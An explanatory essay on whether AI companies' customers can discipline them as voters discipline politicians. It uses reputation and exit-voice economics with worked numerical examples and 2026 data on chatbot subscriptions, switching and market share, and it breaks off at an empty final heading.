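# Can customers discipline AI companies the way voters discipline politicians?

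## In what sense do customers vote on AI companies?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop large AI models and sell access to them, both to the public as chatbots and to businesses that build them into their own products. Market discipline is economists' term for the pressure that the risk of losing customers puts on a firm's conduct. Some people hope it will keep AI developers careful, roughly as the prospect of losing an election keeps a government careful. The comparison between buying and voting is much older than AI, and economists have used it both to praise markets and to show how little a purchase resembles a ballot.

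### The dollar vote

Early in the twentieth century, the American economist Frank Fetter wrote that "the market is a democracy where every penny gives a right to vote". The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises took up the idea in *Socialism*. Responding to people who wanted workers to govern industry, he argued that consumers already govern it, because a producer who ignores them loses money and, if he persists, loses his property to someone who will serve them better. Mises thought this mandate was stricter than a parliamentary one because consumers can revoke it at any moment.

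The term for this power of buyers over what firms produce, consumer sovereignty, came a little later. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, reports that writers usually trace it to William Hutt's 1936 book *Economists and the Public*, and that Hutt was concerned with who should hold power in a free society and gave only passing attention to whether markets are efficient. Power is also what matters with AI companies, because users may get excellent value from a chatbot and still have no influence over the company that makes it.

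The economist James Buchanan, who later won a Nobel prize for applying economic reasoning to politics, criticized the comparison between buying and voting in his 1954 article "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market". Buchanan (1954, French translation *Vote et marché*) accepts that "one dollar, one vote" is partly apt. But he objects that the slogan draws attention to only one difference between markets and voting, the unequal number of dollars people hold, and obscures five others that would remain if everybody had the same income.

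Buying differs from voting in several ways that favour the buyer. A buyer gets what she picks, whereas even a well-informed voter can't know which option will win. A buyer can also divide her money, so choosing more of one good means only somewhat less of another, while a voter can't split her ballot and the options on it usually exclude one another. Buchanan therefore thought that a majority never overrules a buyer, except where production is worthwhile only on a large scale. In that case a product needs enough buyers to keep it going, and a customer whose favourite attracts too few others will eventually lose it. Large AI models fit this exception fairly well, because a developer spends heavily to train a model before anyone pays for it and then has to keep it running. When a developer withdraws a model for lack of demand, the users who preferred it have in effect been outvoted.

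Buyers also bear the consequences of their choices. Buchanan, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), wrote that responsibility in the market is "uniquely concentrated on the chooser". A buyer pays a cost, receives a benefit and cannot abstain, while a voter normally faces neither a sure benefit nor a cost that he can trace to his own vote. Buchanan inferred that people weigh costs more precisely when they shop than when they vote, but added that the costs they weigh need not be the right ones for society. Someone paying for a chatbot has good reason to find out whether it helps with her work, but much less reason to find out how its maker tests for dangerous behaviour.

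The most serious problem with the analogy is that people think they are doing different things when they vote and when they shop. A voter knows that he is choosing for a group, so he considers his values, while a shopper considers her own tastes. Buchanan's example is a man who votes for prohibition but sees no contradiction in still visiting his bootlegger. Another example is a businessman who puts up a billboard because the law allows it but would vote to ban all billboards, including his own. Similarly, a person can use the most capable chatbot every day and support a candidate who promises to restrict the company that sells it. Her subscription is good evidence of what she thinks of the product but poor evidence of what she thinks of the company's conduct. Buchanan did allow that, in rare cases such as a consumers' strike, buyers become aware of the wider effect of their spending and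 act on it. People who organize a boycott of an AI company are likewise trying to get customers to shop as if they were voting.

### Punishing the past and choosing for the future

Mises describes two mechanisms in his account of the market. Producers obey consumers because they fear losses, and others replace producers who will not or cannot obey. Researchers who study elections separate these mechanisms, drawing on models by Robert Barro, John Ferejohn and James Fearon. Fearon's model appears in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (2012), a chapter first printed in 1999. Here "agent" has its economic meaning of anyone who acts on another's behalf, not necessarily software.

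Sanctioning means keeping or dismissing an agent according to its past conduct, so that the threat of dismissal influences its conduct. For example, a householder is sanctioning when she tells her cleaner she will dismiss him if he keeps skipping the kitchen. Selection means keeping or dismissing an agent in order to have a better kind of agent in future, whether or not the threat changes anyone's conduct. For example, a café owner is selecting when she tries two bakers for a week each and keeps the one with the better bread, even if she threatened neither.

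A single decision to keep or replace someone can punish past conduct, select a better person, or do both. When the householder dismisses the cleaner, she carries out a threat to punish bad work and makes room for a cleaner who may be more conscientious by nature. The effect depends on the kind of person who faces dismissal. Olken's MIT lecture slides, *Voting*, divide politicians into good types, who always behave well, bad types, who never do, and opportunists, who behave well when it benefits them. Threats work only on opportunists. An opportunist behaves well if the value of the post to him, multiplied by how much good conduct raises his chance of keeping it, is at least as large as what he would gain by misbehaving. If the post is worth 100 to him and good conduct raises his chance of keeping it from 60 to 90 per cent, the threat is worth 30, so he will resist a temptation worth 20 but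 give in to one worth 40. A bad type gives in to both because threats don't affect him, but voters still gain by removing him.

People tend to confuse two hopes about how customers could influence AI companies. The first is that a developer that would otherwise cut corners will take more care because it might lose revenue. The second is that revenue will shift towards developers that would have taken care anyway. Either could happen without the other.

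Discipline and selection can even work against each other, as Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) prove for politicians in *Accountability and Information in Elections*. In an invented example, half of all cooks are skilled. Without pressure, a skilled cook spoils one dinner in ten and an unskilled one spoils four in ten, so a diner can put the chance that her cook is skilled at 60 per cent after a good dinner and 20 per cent after a spoiled one. If she threatens to fire any cook who disappoints her, both kinds try harder, and they spoil only 5 and 10 dinners in a hundred. She eats better, but a good dinner now raises her estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent and a spoiled one lowers it only to 33, so she knows less about whom she has hired. This matters once the threat lapses and effort falls back, because the quality of her dinners then depends on the cook's skill. Ashworth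 and colleagues find this conflict only where effort narrows the gap between good and poor agents; where effort widens the gap, pressure improves both conduct and information. Which case applies to AI developers is an open question, though it is easy to imagine every company polishing the behaviour customers see until it no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. Over a longer horizon, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, find conditions in which threats never fully discipline opportunists and conduct improves through selection instead.

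### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which is leaving an organisation, from voice, which is complaining in order to change it. An AI customer exits by cancelling a subscription or switching to a rival's model. Voice can be a complaint to the company, an open letter, or a business client's demand for different contract terms. Exit costs the company money but gives it little explanation, since a cancellation over price and one over principle look the same in the accounts. Voice provides the explanation, but a company can ignore it unless it faces some pressure to respond, which often comes from the possibility that customers will leave.

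Exit and voice can reinforce each other, but Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice. His example was Nigeria's state railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most about bad service, had switched to lorries. Public money covered the railway's losses, so it had no urgent need to win them back. Something similar could happen to an AI company. If the users who follow its conduct most closely all cancel, it loses some revenue and the customers best able to explain what went wrong. If the company is living on investors' money, the lost revenue may not matter much for some time.

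*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models customers who complain because they expect the firm to respond, and finds that they are more likely to complain in markets where a few firms dominate. The paper tests the model on passengers' tweets to major US airlines. The result may be because a firm with high margins loses more profit with each departing customer, so it has more reason to answer complaints. *Taking Voice Seriously*, which reconsiders Hirschman's work fifty years on, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but are less likely to respond when some can leave and others are stuck.

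### Who judges an AI company

Fearon calls one party accountable to another when there is an understanding that the first must act on the second's behalf, and the second has the power to reward or punish the first for how it does so. In this sense, employees are accountable to employers, chief executives to boards, and boards to stockholders. An AI company's customers clearly have some power to reward and punish it. It is much less clear that the company must act on their behalf, since beyond the service contract its managers usually answer to owners. Customers may therefore be able to discipline a company that is not accountable to them in Fearon's full sense.

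Customers also don't form a single electorate. The table compares voters with the main groups that can withhold money from an AI developer.

| Who judges | What they judge | What they go by | The penalty | When it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | A government | Their own circumstances, news, the record in office | Loss of office | On election day |
| Individual users | A chatbot, and its maker only indirectly | The answers they get, price, news | Lost fees and lost use | Any day, one user at a time |
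| Business buyers | A model as part of their own product or work | Their own tests, reliability, contract terms | A lost contract, or usage moved to a rival | At renewal, or at once where they pay by use |
| Governments as buyers | The supplier as well as the product | Procurement and security reviews | A lost contract, sometimes exclusion from later ones | At tender or renewal |
| Investors | The company and its managers | Accounts, growth, private briefings | A lower valuation, refused funds, votes against managers | At funding rounds, or daily where shares trade |

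Governments count here only as customers. When a legislature fines a company or bans a product, it uses public authority, and the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's purchases. Users can also reject a model without rejecting the company that makes it. Someone who dislikes one version of a chatbot and switches to another from the same developer expresses a preference without taking business away from the developer.

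### Where the vote and the purchase part ways

Unlike votes, purchases carry unequal weight. A user who pays $20 a month spends $240 a year, so a corporate contract worth $10 million a year brings in as much revenue as about 42,000 such users. People on a free plan matter only to the extent that the company values their attention, their data or the chance that they will pay later.

Unlike voters, who decide together on a fixed date, customers leave a company one at a time. A governing party that drops from 52 to 48 per cent in a two-party race loses office, while a company that loses 4 per cent of its customers loses about 4 per cent of its sales and stays in business. The market penalty is better in some ways, since it starts at once, needs no majority, and affects even companies that are far ahead, whereas a politician in a safe seat could ignore the same four-point loss. But when customers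 leave at different times over a year and for many different reasons, their departures seldom amount to a collective judgment on any one issue.

Unlike a voter, who helps to choose for everyone, a customer chooses for herself. This works well for product features, since people with different tastes can use different chatbots. It works less well for a company's general conduct, such as which contracts it signs and how thoroughly it tests a model, because that conduct is the same for all its customers. If some customers force an improvement by leaving, those who stayed benefit too, so each has a reason to let the others bear the inconvenience.

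Finally, the people a model harms may not be its customers. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a purchase an externality. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, the victim is not the customer, and when an employer uses a model to screen job applications, the applicants have no subscription to cancel. Suppose a safeguard would add $2 to each customer's monthly bill, but prevent 50 cents' worth of harm to that customer and $5 worth to outsiders. The safeguard is worth having, but a customer who considers only herself will choose a cheaper rival without it. Buchanan noted in 1954 that people choosing in a market ignore such costs to others. The same customer might well vote to require the safeguard of every developer. Elections may not solve the problem, because the need for re-election can also lead officials to pander to public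 opinion and neglect minorities, as Maskin and Tirole point out in *The Politician and the Judge*. But elections at least give a vote to the outsiders who are adult citizens.

Customers can hold an AI company to good conduct only so far as they can leave, can see what matters, and care about it. Leaving has to be easy enough that a threat to leave is believable. Even voters have trouble seeing what matters. Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999), in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, give the example of a subsidy that costs each American $5.75 a year and brings the sugar industry $1.5 billion. Learning about it would cost a voter more than $5.75, so most never do. A chatbot user who stands to gain a few cents from a developer's better testing has as little reason to read the test reports. Customers who know about a problem and can leave may still stay, because the harm falls on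 someone else or because they like the product as it is.

A shortfall in any one of these reduces the penalty, and the effects multiply. If half of a company's customers could switch without much trouble, a fifth of those hear about some misconduct, and a fifth of those care enough to leave, the company loses two customers in every hundred. If all customers pay the same, any practice that raises what the company earns from each remaining customer by 3 per cent still leaves it better off.

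## When does the fear of losing customers keep a firm careful?

That calculation compares one year's lost sales with one year's extra earnings. It understates the penalty, because a customer who leaves for good won't buy in later years either. A firm tempted to cut corners has to compare what it would save now with everything it could still earn from the customers it might lose.

The standard account of this comparison is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They model a firm that sells something whose quality customers can't check before paying, and whose promises no court will enforce. Its managers want only wealth and don't value honesty for its own sake, so they correspond to the opportunists in the election models. Klein and Leffler also make an assumption that strongly favors customers, which is that buyers talk to one another at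 no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them by the next purchase.

The threat of losing customers doesn't keep a firm careful at the price that textbook competition produces. That price only just covers the cost of good work, so a firm earns nothing extra by being honest. It has nothing to lose when its customers leave, so it cheats. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for anything above the lowest quality they can verify, so nobody supplies the better product.

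Customers can keep a firm careful by paying more than good work costs. The extra is the quality premium, which Klein and Leffler call "protection money". It gives the firm a stream of profit that it would lose if customers caught it cutting quality. The firm stays honest as long as that stream is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

### The condition in numbers

Suppose a customer pays a price p every year. Serving her costs the firm H if it is careful and a smaller amount L if it is careless. The firm values a dollar earned next year at d dollars today, so a patient firm has a d close to 1. Each year the firm is careless, customers find out with probability q, and if they do, they all leave and never return.

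A careful firm earns p − H every year. Counting each later year at d times the one before, the whole stream is worth (p − H)/(1 − d). A careless firm earns the larger sum p − L, but it still has its customers the following year only with probability 1 − q, so each later year counts for d(1 − q) times the one before. Care therefore pays if

(p − H)/(1 − d) ≥ (p − L)/(1 − d(1 − q)).

In an invented example, a firm charges each customer $20 a year, serving that customer costs $12 with care and $8 without, and d = 0.9. Care is then worth $80 per customer. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10 per cent, carelessness is worth only $63, so the firm takes care. If the chance is 2 per cent, carelessness is worth $102, so the firm is careless. The two are worth the same at about 5.6 per cent, because carelessness saves $4 this year but risks losing a customer who will be worth $80 a year from now,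 or $72 in today's money, and 4 divided by 72 is about 5.6 per cent.

| Case | Value of care | Value of carelessness at q = 10% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price $20, d = 0.9 | $80 | $63 | 5.6% |
| Price $14, d = 0.9 | $20 | $32 | 22% |
| Price $20, d = 0.5 | $16 | $22 | 50% |

Cutting the price to $14 leaves the saving from carelessness at $4 but shrinks the careful firm's margin from $8 to $2. Deterring the firm now takes a 22 per cent chance of discovery, where 10 per cent was enough before. Restoring the price but making the firm impatient weakens deterrence even more, because the firm now values next year's profit at half of this year's and halves the value again for each year after that.

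The condition also assumes that every customer leaves once the carelessness becomes known. In the earlier example of misconduct, only 2 per cent left. For a firm that goes by its average loss, that is the same as a q of 2 per cent, which makes carelessness profitable in every row of the table.

Rearranging the condition gives the lowest price that keeps the firm careful, which is H + r(H − L)/q. Here r is the interest rate implied by d, about 11 per cent when d is 0.9. The price has to be about $16.40 when q is 10 per cent and about $34 when q is 2 per cent. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, by the economist Carl Shapiro (1983), develops the same idea into a theory of prices across a whole market. It treats the premium as the return on an investment as well as a deterrent. A new firm has no reputation, so it has to sell good products at the price of poor ones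 for a time, and the later premium repays that loss.

Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper, shows that the required premium grows when quality is hard to detect even after purchase, as with safety features. It also grows when people buy rarely or when a flaw takes a long time to show, and a flaw that stays hidden for three periods roughly triples it. Some of the harms that worry people about AI are of this sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Disclosure rules could help by raising q, while a legal minimum standard affects L. If the law makes the cheapest permitted product cost $10 rather than $8, the break-even chance in the first row falls by half, to 2.8 per cent, but buyers who were content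 with the cheaper version lose it.

Customers also need to know whether the price they pay is high enough to give the firm a profit worth protecting. As Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out in discussing Klein and Leffler's model, a high price reassures buyers only if they know what the product costs to make. A chatbot subscriber doesn't know how much the developer spends on testing or on computing to answer her questions, so she can't tell whether her $20 subscription earns a comfortable margin or loses money. If it loses money, the developer has no current margin to protect, and only the profits it hopes to make later can deter it from carelessness.

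### Why more competition can help or hurt

Fierce price competition makes it easier for customers to leave, but it also reduces the profit a firm loses when they do. In the example, a price war that cuts the price from $20 to $14 raises the break-even chance fourfold, so customers would have to be four times as likely to notice and leave for the firm to stay as careful as it was. Whether AI companies face such a price war depends partly on how readily subscribers switch to save a few dollars.

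Competition can keep a firm careful even after its reputation is secure. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) starts from an argument by the economist Bengt Holmström about a sole supplier. If the supplier always takes care, its customers eventually become sure that it is a careful firm and blame any failure on bad luck. It can then slack off without penalty, so its care doesn't last. When there are rivals, a disappointed customer may leave even if she still thinks her firm is good, because another firm with a cleaner record is now a better bet. Hörner constructs a model in which customers leave after a single bad experience, and firms capable of care always take it.

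Prices in Hörner's market follow Shapiro's pattern. Firms start by selling at a loss, raise their prices as their record lengthens, and end with a premium equal to the interest rate times the cost of effort, divided by a measure of how well results reveal effort. The system is harsh, because careful firms that were unlucky lose all their customers too. It is also fragile, since Hörner notes that his basic result breaks down if customers face any switching cost. Customers who are nearly certain that a firm is careful will eventually decide that one failure isn't worth the trouble of moving.

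Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, finds that competition can eliminate the premium. Her argument depends on the fact that, under the condition, this year's price has no effect on whether the firm takes care this year. Carelessness saves the same $4 at any price, and only the prospect of losing future profits deters it.

Suppose every firm charges $16.40, the lowest price that keeps it careful when q is 10 per cent, and one firm drops to $14 for a year. It gives up about $2.40 on each existing customer. Its promise of quality is still believable, because next year it will be back at $16.40 with as much to lose as before. Each new customer who stays is worth about $42, so the discount pays if it enlarges the firm's customer base by about 6 per cent. The same is true for every other firm. Kranton proves that if a temporary price cut wins enough lasting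 customers, and doesn't make the firm's market share more erratic, no stable arrangement exists in which firms always supply high quality, unless firms punish one another for cutting prices. Her examples of institutions that protected the margin include medieval guilds and the American Medical Association, which limited entry as well as policing standards.

Hörner and Kranton disagree about how buyers interpret a discount. In Hörner's market, buyers take it as a sign that the firm is about to lower its quality, so no firm undercuts its rivals. In Kranton's, buyers reason that a one-year discount leaves the firm's future profits intact, so they accept it. People who use a free or discounted chatbot probably don't see the low price as a warning about safety testing, so AI is closer to Kranton's market in this respect.

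In both models, a firm that disappoints its customers earns nothing afterwards. Bar-Isaac's *Imperfect competition and commitment* (2004) lets such a firm keep selling at a lower price, which changes the effect of competition. Suppose the customers in the first row of the table have no other supplier. When they learn of the carelessness they stay, but will pay only $14. The firm still earns $6 a year, worth $60 in all, so it loses $20 instead of $80. The break-even chance rises to 22 per cent, as it did after the price war. A few rivals would restore the penalty by taking those customers away, but a great many would compete away the profit that makes a good reputation valuable.

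Bar-Isaac gets this rise and fall in a model where one firm is tempted to cut quality and its rivals are reliable. In one numerical example, the firm can credibly promise high quality when it has between 3 and 23 rivals, but not when it has fewer or more. That range depends on the numbers he chose, so it isn't a guide to the ideal number of AI developers. More generally in his model, the tempted firm can never credibly promise high quality once it has enough rivals.

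The evidence on actual markets is thin. Kranton reviews a handful of studies, none about AI. The closest is Nancy Rose's 1990 study of US airlines, which found that more profitable carriers had better safety records, especially among small carriers and in the incident data for the years after deregulation. That fits the theory, but an airline in financial trouble may also skimp on maintenance because it lacks the cash, even if it worries about losing passengers. John Kwoka's 1984 study found that where optometrists advertised, the price and quality of their services were both lower.

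*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more favourable result without relying on reputation. It models businesses that build products on a developer's AI and bear costs when that AI is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for access to a safer AI, and competition among them generally raises investment in safety. The mechanism covers only harms that cost those businesses money.

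### When there is little future to protect

Every version of the argument assumes that the firm expects future sales. Klein and Leffler consider a firm whose closing year everyone knows. In that year it has no later sales to lose, so it would cheat at any price, and customers will pay only for minimum quality. The firm then has no profitable sales to protect in the year before, so it would cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the firm never sells high quality. Klein and Leffler add that this happens only if the date is known. If customers know only that firms don't last forever, a price premium can still deter cheating, though some customers will buy from a firm in its final year.

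The more likely a firm thinks it is that its market will disappear in any given year, the weaker its incentive to be careful, even if the firm is wrong. If a firm with d = 0.9 believes there is a one in ten chance each year that its market will disappear, it behaves as though d were 0.81, and the break-even chance of discovery in the first row of the table roughly doubles, to 12 per cent. If it believes the yearly chance is 44 per cent, it behaves like the impatient firm in the last row.

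Some people in AI expect the contest for leadership to end soon. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies racing for a commercial prize during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Gan assumes, following a published scenario, that the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and calculates that a common rule on research effort would lengthen it to 69 months. In the main calibration, most of the extra pressure to hurry comes from the contest for the prize. The model leaves revenue from current customers out of the companies' final payoff, so it can't show that those customers are powerless. It does describe how companies would behave if they thought that revenue was negligible compared with the prize.

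This kind of race weakens customers' power over companies, whoever wins. A company that expects to lose has little future business to protect, and one that expects to win may expect its customers to have nowhere else to go, as with Bar-Isaac's firm without rivals.

Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler observe that a firm with rising demand needs a smaller premium, because it has more to lose in future than its present sales suggest. If sales grow by 5 per cent a year in the first row of the table, the break-even chance falls from 5.6 to about 2.9 per cent. An AI company that expects years of growth, and thinks it would lose that growth after a scandal, has a strong reason to be careful even if its current margin is small. It has much less reason if it expects one decisive contest within two years.

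A rare catastrophe is a different problem, because the firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose the firm in the first row has a million customers. Carelessness saves it $4 million a year, and its future is worth $72 million in today's money. If carelessness adds a one in a thousand yearly chance of an accident that destroys the company, the company's expected loss is $72,000 a year, and it will not spend $4 million to avoid that. Now suppose the accident would also cost other people $10 billion. Their expected loss is $10 million a year, so the precaution is well worth $4 million, but the company's own expected loss is still $72,000. Customers can't add to the penalty by leaving, because the accident has already destroyed the company. They could still react to smaller accidents and near misses, if they hear of them.

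A large enough risk of ruin can restrain companies even without pressure from customers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that advance their technology while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A firm that gets too far ahead of that knowledge exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race at full speed, but it is stable for both to hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. More patient firms are more likely to hold back, and restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time.

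This result is only partly comforting, because the low-danger case is the one in the example above, where the chance of disaster is small for the company but the damage to everyone else is enormous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives more reason for concern. When the winner takes nearly everything, companies in its model deploy early under a range of conditions even though they expect a loss on average, because waiting would let a rival win.

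A large AI company that has spent heavily on its brand has reason to protect it, perhaps for decades. Klein and Leffler's paper treats such spending as a kind of collateral, because the brand loses its value once customers stop trusting the firm. Other investments keep a firm careful only if they would lose their value in the same way. If half of the $80 in the first row were a return on equipment that the firm could sell to someone else, disgrace would cost it $40, and the break-even chance would double to 11 per cent. Data centres and chips are partly like that equipment, since a developer that lost its customers could rent the capacity to a competitor. Money already spent on training a model is harder to recover, but the model becomes obsolete within a year or two, so it gives the developer little reason to plan further ahead.

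Klein and Leffler also point out that past spending has no direct influence on what a firm does next. Customers can infer from a large investment that the firm expected large profits at the time, and the prospect of those profits deters carelessness. If the firm stops expecting them, the original investment won't keep it careful, however large it was. A company with many products has more to lose, but only if customers who distrust one product also leave the others. Google sells AI models alongside search advertising and email, and a user who distrusts its chatbot may well keep her email account.

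Managers may also have a shorter horizon than the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, a 2025 article on insuring AI developers, argues that managers probably give too much weight to short-term revenue growth and too little to long-term safety. A manager who has an even chance of leaving each year, and cares only about profits earned while she is there, behaves as though d were 0.45. In the first row of the table, care would be worthwhile for her only if the yearly chance of discovery were at least 61 per cent. Paying her in shares can lengthen her horizon, because the share price reflects profits that investors expect after she leaves. This works only if investors can detect the carelessness before she sells.

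## How easily can AI customers leave?

A firm's reputation protects its customers only if they can act on it, and Hörner's argument for competition fails if they lose anything by switching. Economists call this loss a switching cost, and it can include money, time, saved data or habits. Customers who already multihome, meaning they use several competing services, lose little by dropping one.

### Paying subscribers

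The best evidence on who leaves comes from US credit and debit card records. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses records from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions, to identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. People spread their spending over several cards, so the main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions. That leaves 82 million consumers, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026).

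In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of these consumers paid at least one of the four companies. OpenAI had 2.4 per cent and Anthropic 0.5 per cent, and nearly all subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Most don't stay long. Depending on the company, between 20 and 45 per cent of subscribers are still paying a year later. IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, breaks this down by company. OpenAI keeps 77 per cent of new subscribers after a month and about 45 per cent after a year, xAI keeps 33 per cent for a year, Anthropic 30 and Google 25. Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70 per cent. (The paper's own range starts at 20, so the breakdown may use a slightly different measure.)

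Someone who stops paying for ChatGPT may keep using the free version. Card records don't show whether she does or why she cancelled, and they leave out people whose employers pay. Data from PNC, a US bank, look a little more favourable to the companies. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC found subscriptions "getting stickier", although Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, puts the average subscription in the same data at only seven months.

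Some of the people who leave go to a rival, and they tend to do so when it has something new. In the month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the share of users who switch to that company from another or renew rises by about 25 per cent, and it is still up 23 per cent the month after. If 20 users in a thousand would have switched or renewed in an ordinary month, 25 do so in a release month.

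Egan and colleagues then fit a model of demand to these records to learn why people pay for two services. Someone who subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude may like AI a great deal, or each product may make the other more useful to her. These explanations imply opposite effects on competition, because in the second case a rival's success helps a company keep its customers. Following the same people over time helps to tell the two apart. The estimates favour the first explanation: tastes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's products have a correlation of 0.89, and a person who already has one service gains less from adding another. Paying for several services at once is common, but has become less so as the companies' products have come to do more of the same things.

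Subscribers are also very sensitive to price. The estimated elasticity is about −4.6, so a 10 per cent price rise would drive away roughly 46 per cent of them. By a textbook rule, a firm that sets its price to maximize current profit keeps a margin of one divided by the elasticity, here about 22 per cent of the price. If the estimate applies when one company alone raises its price, that margin is $4.35 on a $20 subscription. The firm in the earlier example kept $8. With a margin of $4.35 instead, the chance of discovery needed to deter carelessness rises from 5.6 to about 10 per cent.

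Low retention creates a second problem for market discipline because a company has little to lose from a customer who was about to leave anyway. The table uses the same invented firm, which charges $20 a year and saves $4 per customer by being careless, but now some customers leave each year for unrelated reasons.

| Customers who would stay another year | Future profit at stake per customer | Break-even chance of discovery |
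|---|---|---|
| 100% | $72 | 5.6% |
| 70% | $13.60 | 29% |
| 45% | $5.40 | 73% |
| 25% | $2.30 | None is high enough |

At OpenAI's 45 per cent, the firm takes care only if customers are very likely to find out, and at Google's 25 per cent it would be careless even if they were certain to. But this counts only the customers the firm already has. If newcomers replace everyone who leaves, and would stop coming after a scandal, the firm's whole future business is at stake again and the break-even chance of discovery falls back to 5.6 per cent. So an AI company with high turnover has reason to worry mainly about its reputation among people who haven't subscribed yet, or who have left and might return.

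### ChatGPT's falling share

Most people who use chatbots don't pay for them. Illingworth cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 49 per cent of US adults had used one, many times the share who subscribe. Counts of all users, paying or not, seem at first to show a large movement away from the market leader. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, counts unique users across mobile apps and the web. By that measure, ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell below half for the first time in March 2026. Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, reports that by May 31 it was 46.4 per cent, against 27.7 for Google's Gemini and 10.3 for Claude.

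ChatGPT was growing throughout. Pearl puts the year's growth in monthly users at 62 per cent for ChatGPT and 640 per cent for Claude. A service can lose market share without losing any users. If it grows from 60 users in a market of 100 to 93 in a market of 200, its share falls from 60 per cent to under 47 per cent.

The way market shares are calculated makes it even harder to tell from them how many customers have left. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts monthly users at more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each figure by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower probably adds up the users of every assistant and counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. In that case, ChatGPT's share falls whenever one of its users also tries Gemini. Some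 people uninstalled ChatGPT in March over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, but we can't tell from its share how much of the drop came from them and how much from people who added a second app.

*State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's own summary, reports that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month on it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini (Huang, 2026). If those averages hold for all the users above, ChatGPT still has about 70 per cent of the time people spend on the three.

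Research summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School used app-store data to follow seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that one leading assistant gained at another's expense. This is compatible with the card data, since a launch can bring in many new free users while also leading some of the much smaller group of paying users to switch.

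### Developers and firms

Software developers and businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests, and pay according to how much text the model processes. In principle, they can leave more easily than any other customers. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, offers hundreds of them through one API, and switching between them can be as simple as changing the model's name in the request.

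Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. On OpenRouter the leading model usually keeps its place for only a few months. The ten models that led in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of usage, up from about 30 per cent in September, and none of them existed in February. Companies' shares also shifted. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent around the middle, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August.

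Customers can switch models quickly without switching companies, so turnover among models is a poor guide to turnover among companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of rivals' models barely changed.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found the same pattern. It looked at three releases between January and April 2025 and found that users took up better models within weeks, but that releases differed in whether they drew users from existing models or enlarged the market. Fradkin was puzzled that demand for a model persisted when switching seemed so easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent, yet Claude remained more popular.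 He suggests that benchmarks may miss some of what developers value, or that brand and close integration with particular coding tools keep developers from switching.

Fradkin also found that popular apps used a mix of models, which he took as evidence of substantial multihoming. But an app can show a mix even if each of its users favours one model. Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaces the earlier one, followed individual firms on Azure up to June 2025. More than half used a single model in any given month. The share using several had grown from about 25 to about 50 per cent in two years, but most of those firms still gave more than 90 per cent of their usage to one model, which suggests that they were trying out the others. Azure then offered mainly OpenAI's models, so a firm that used two may never have tried another developer.

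Business customers also respond less to price than all this movement suggests. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −1.11, so a 10 per cent higher price goes with about 11 per cent less usage. They compared companies hosting the same open-source model on the same day, so that differences in model quality couldn't distort the result. Moving between hosts of an identical model should be the easiest switch there is, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those moves automatically. The estimate doesn't directly measure how readily a firm would leave OpenAI or Anthropic. The limited evidence on that suggests some reluctance, because open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores and still had only about a quarter of usage by December 2025.

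### What keeps people where they are

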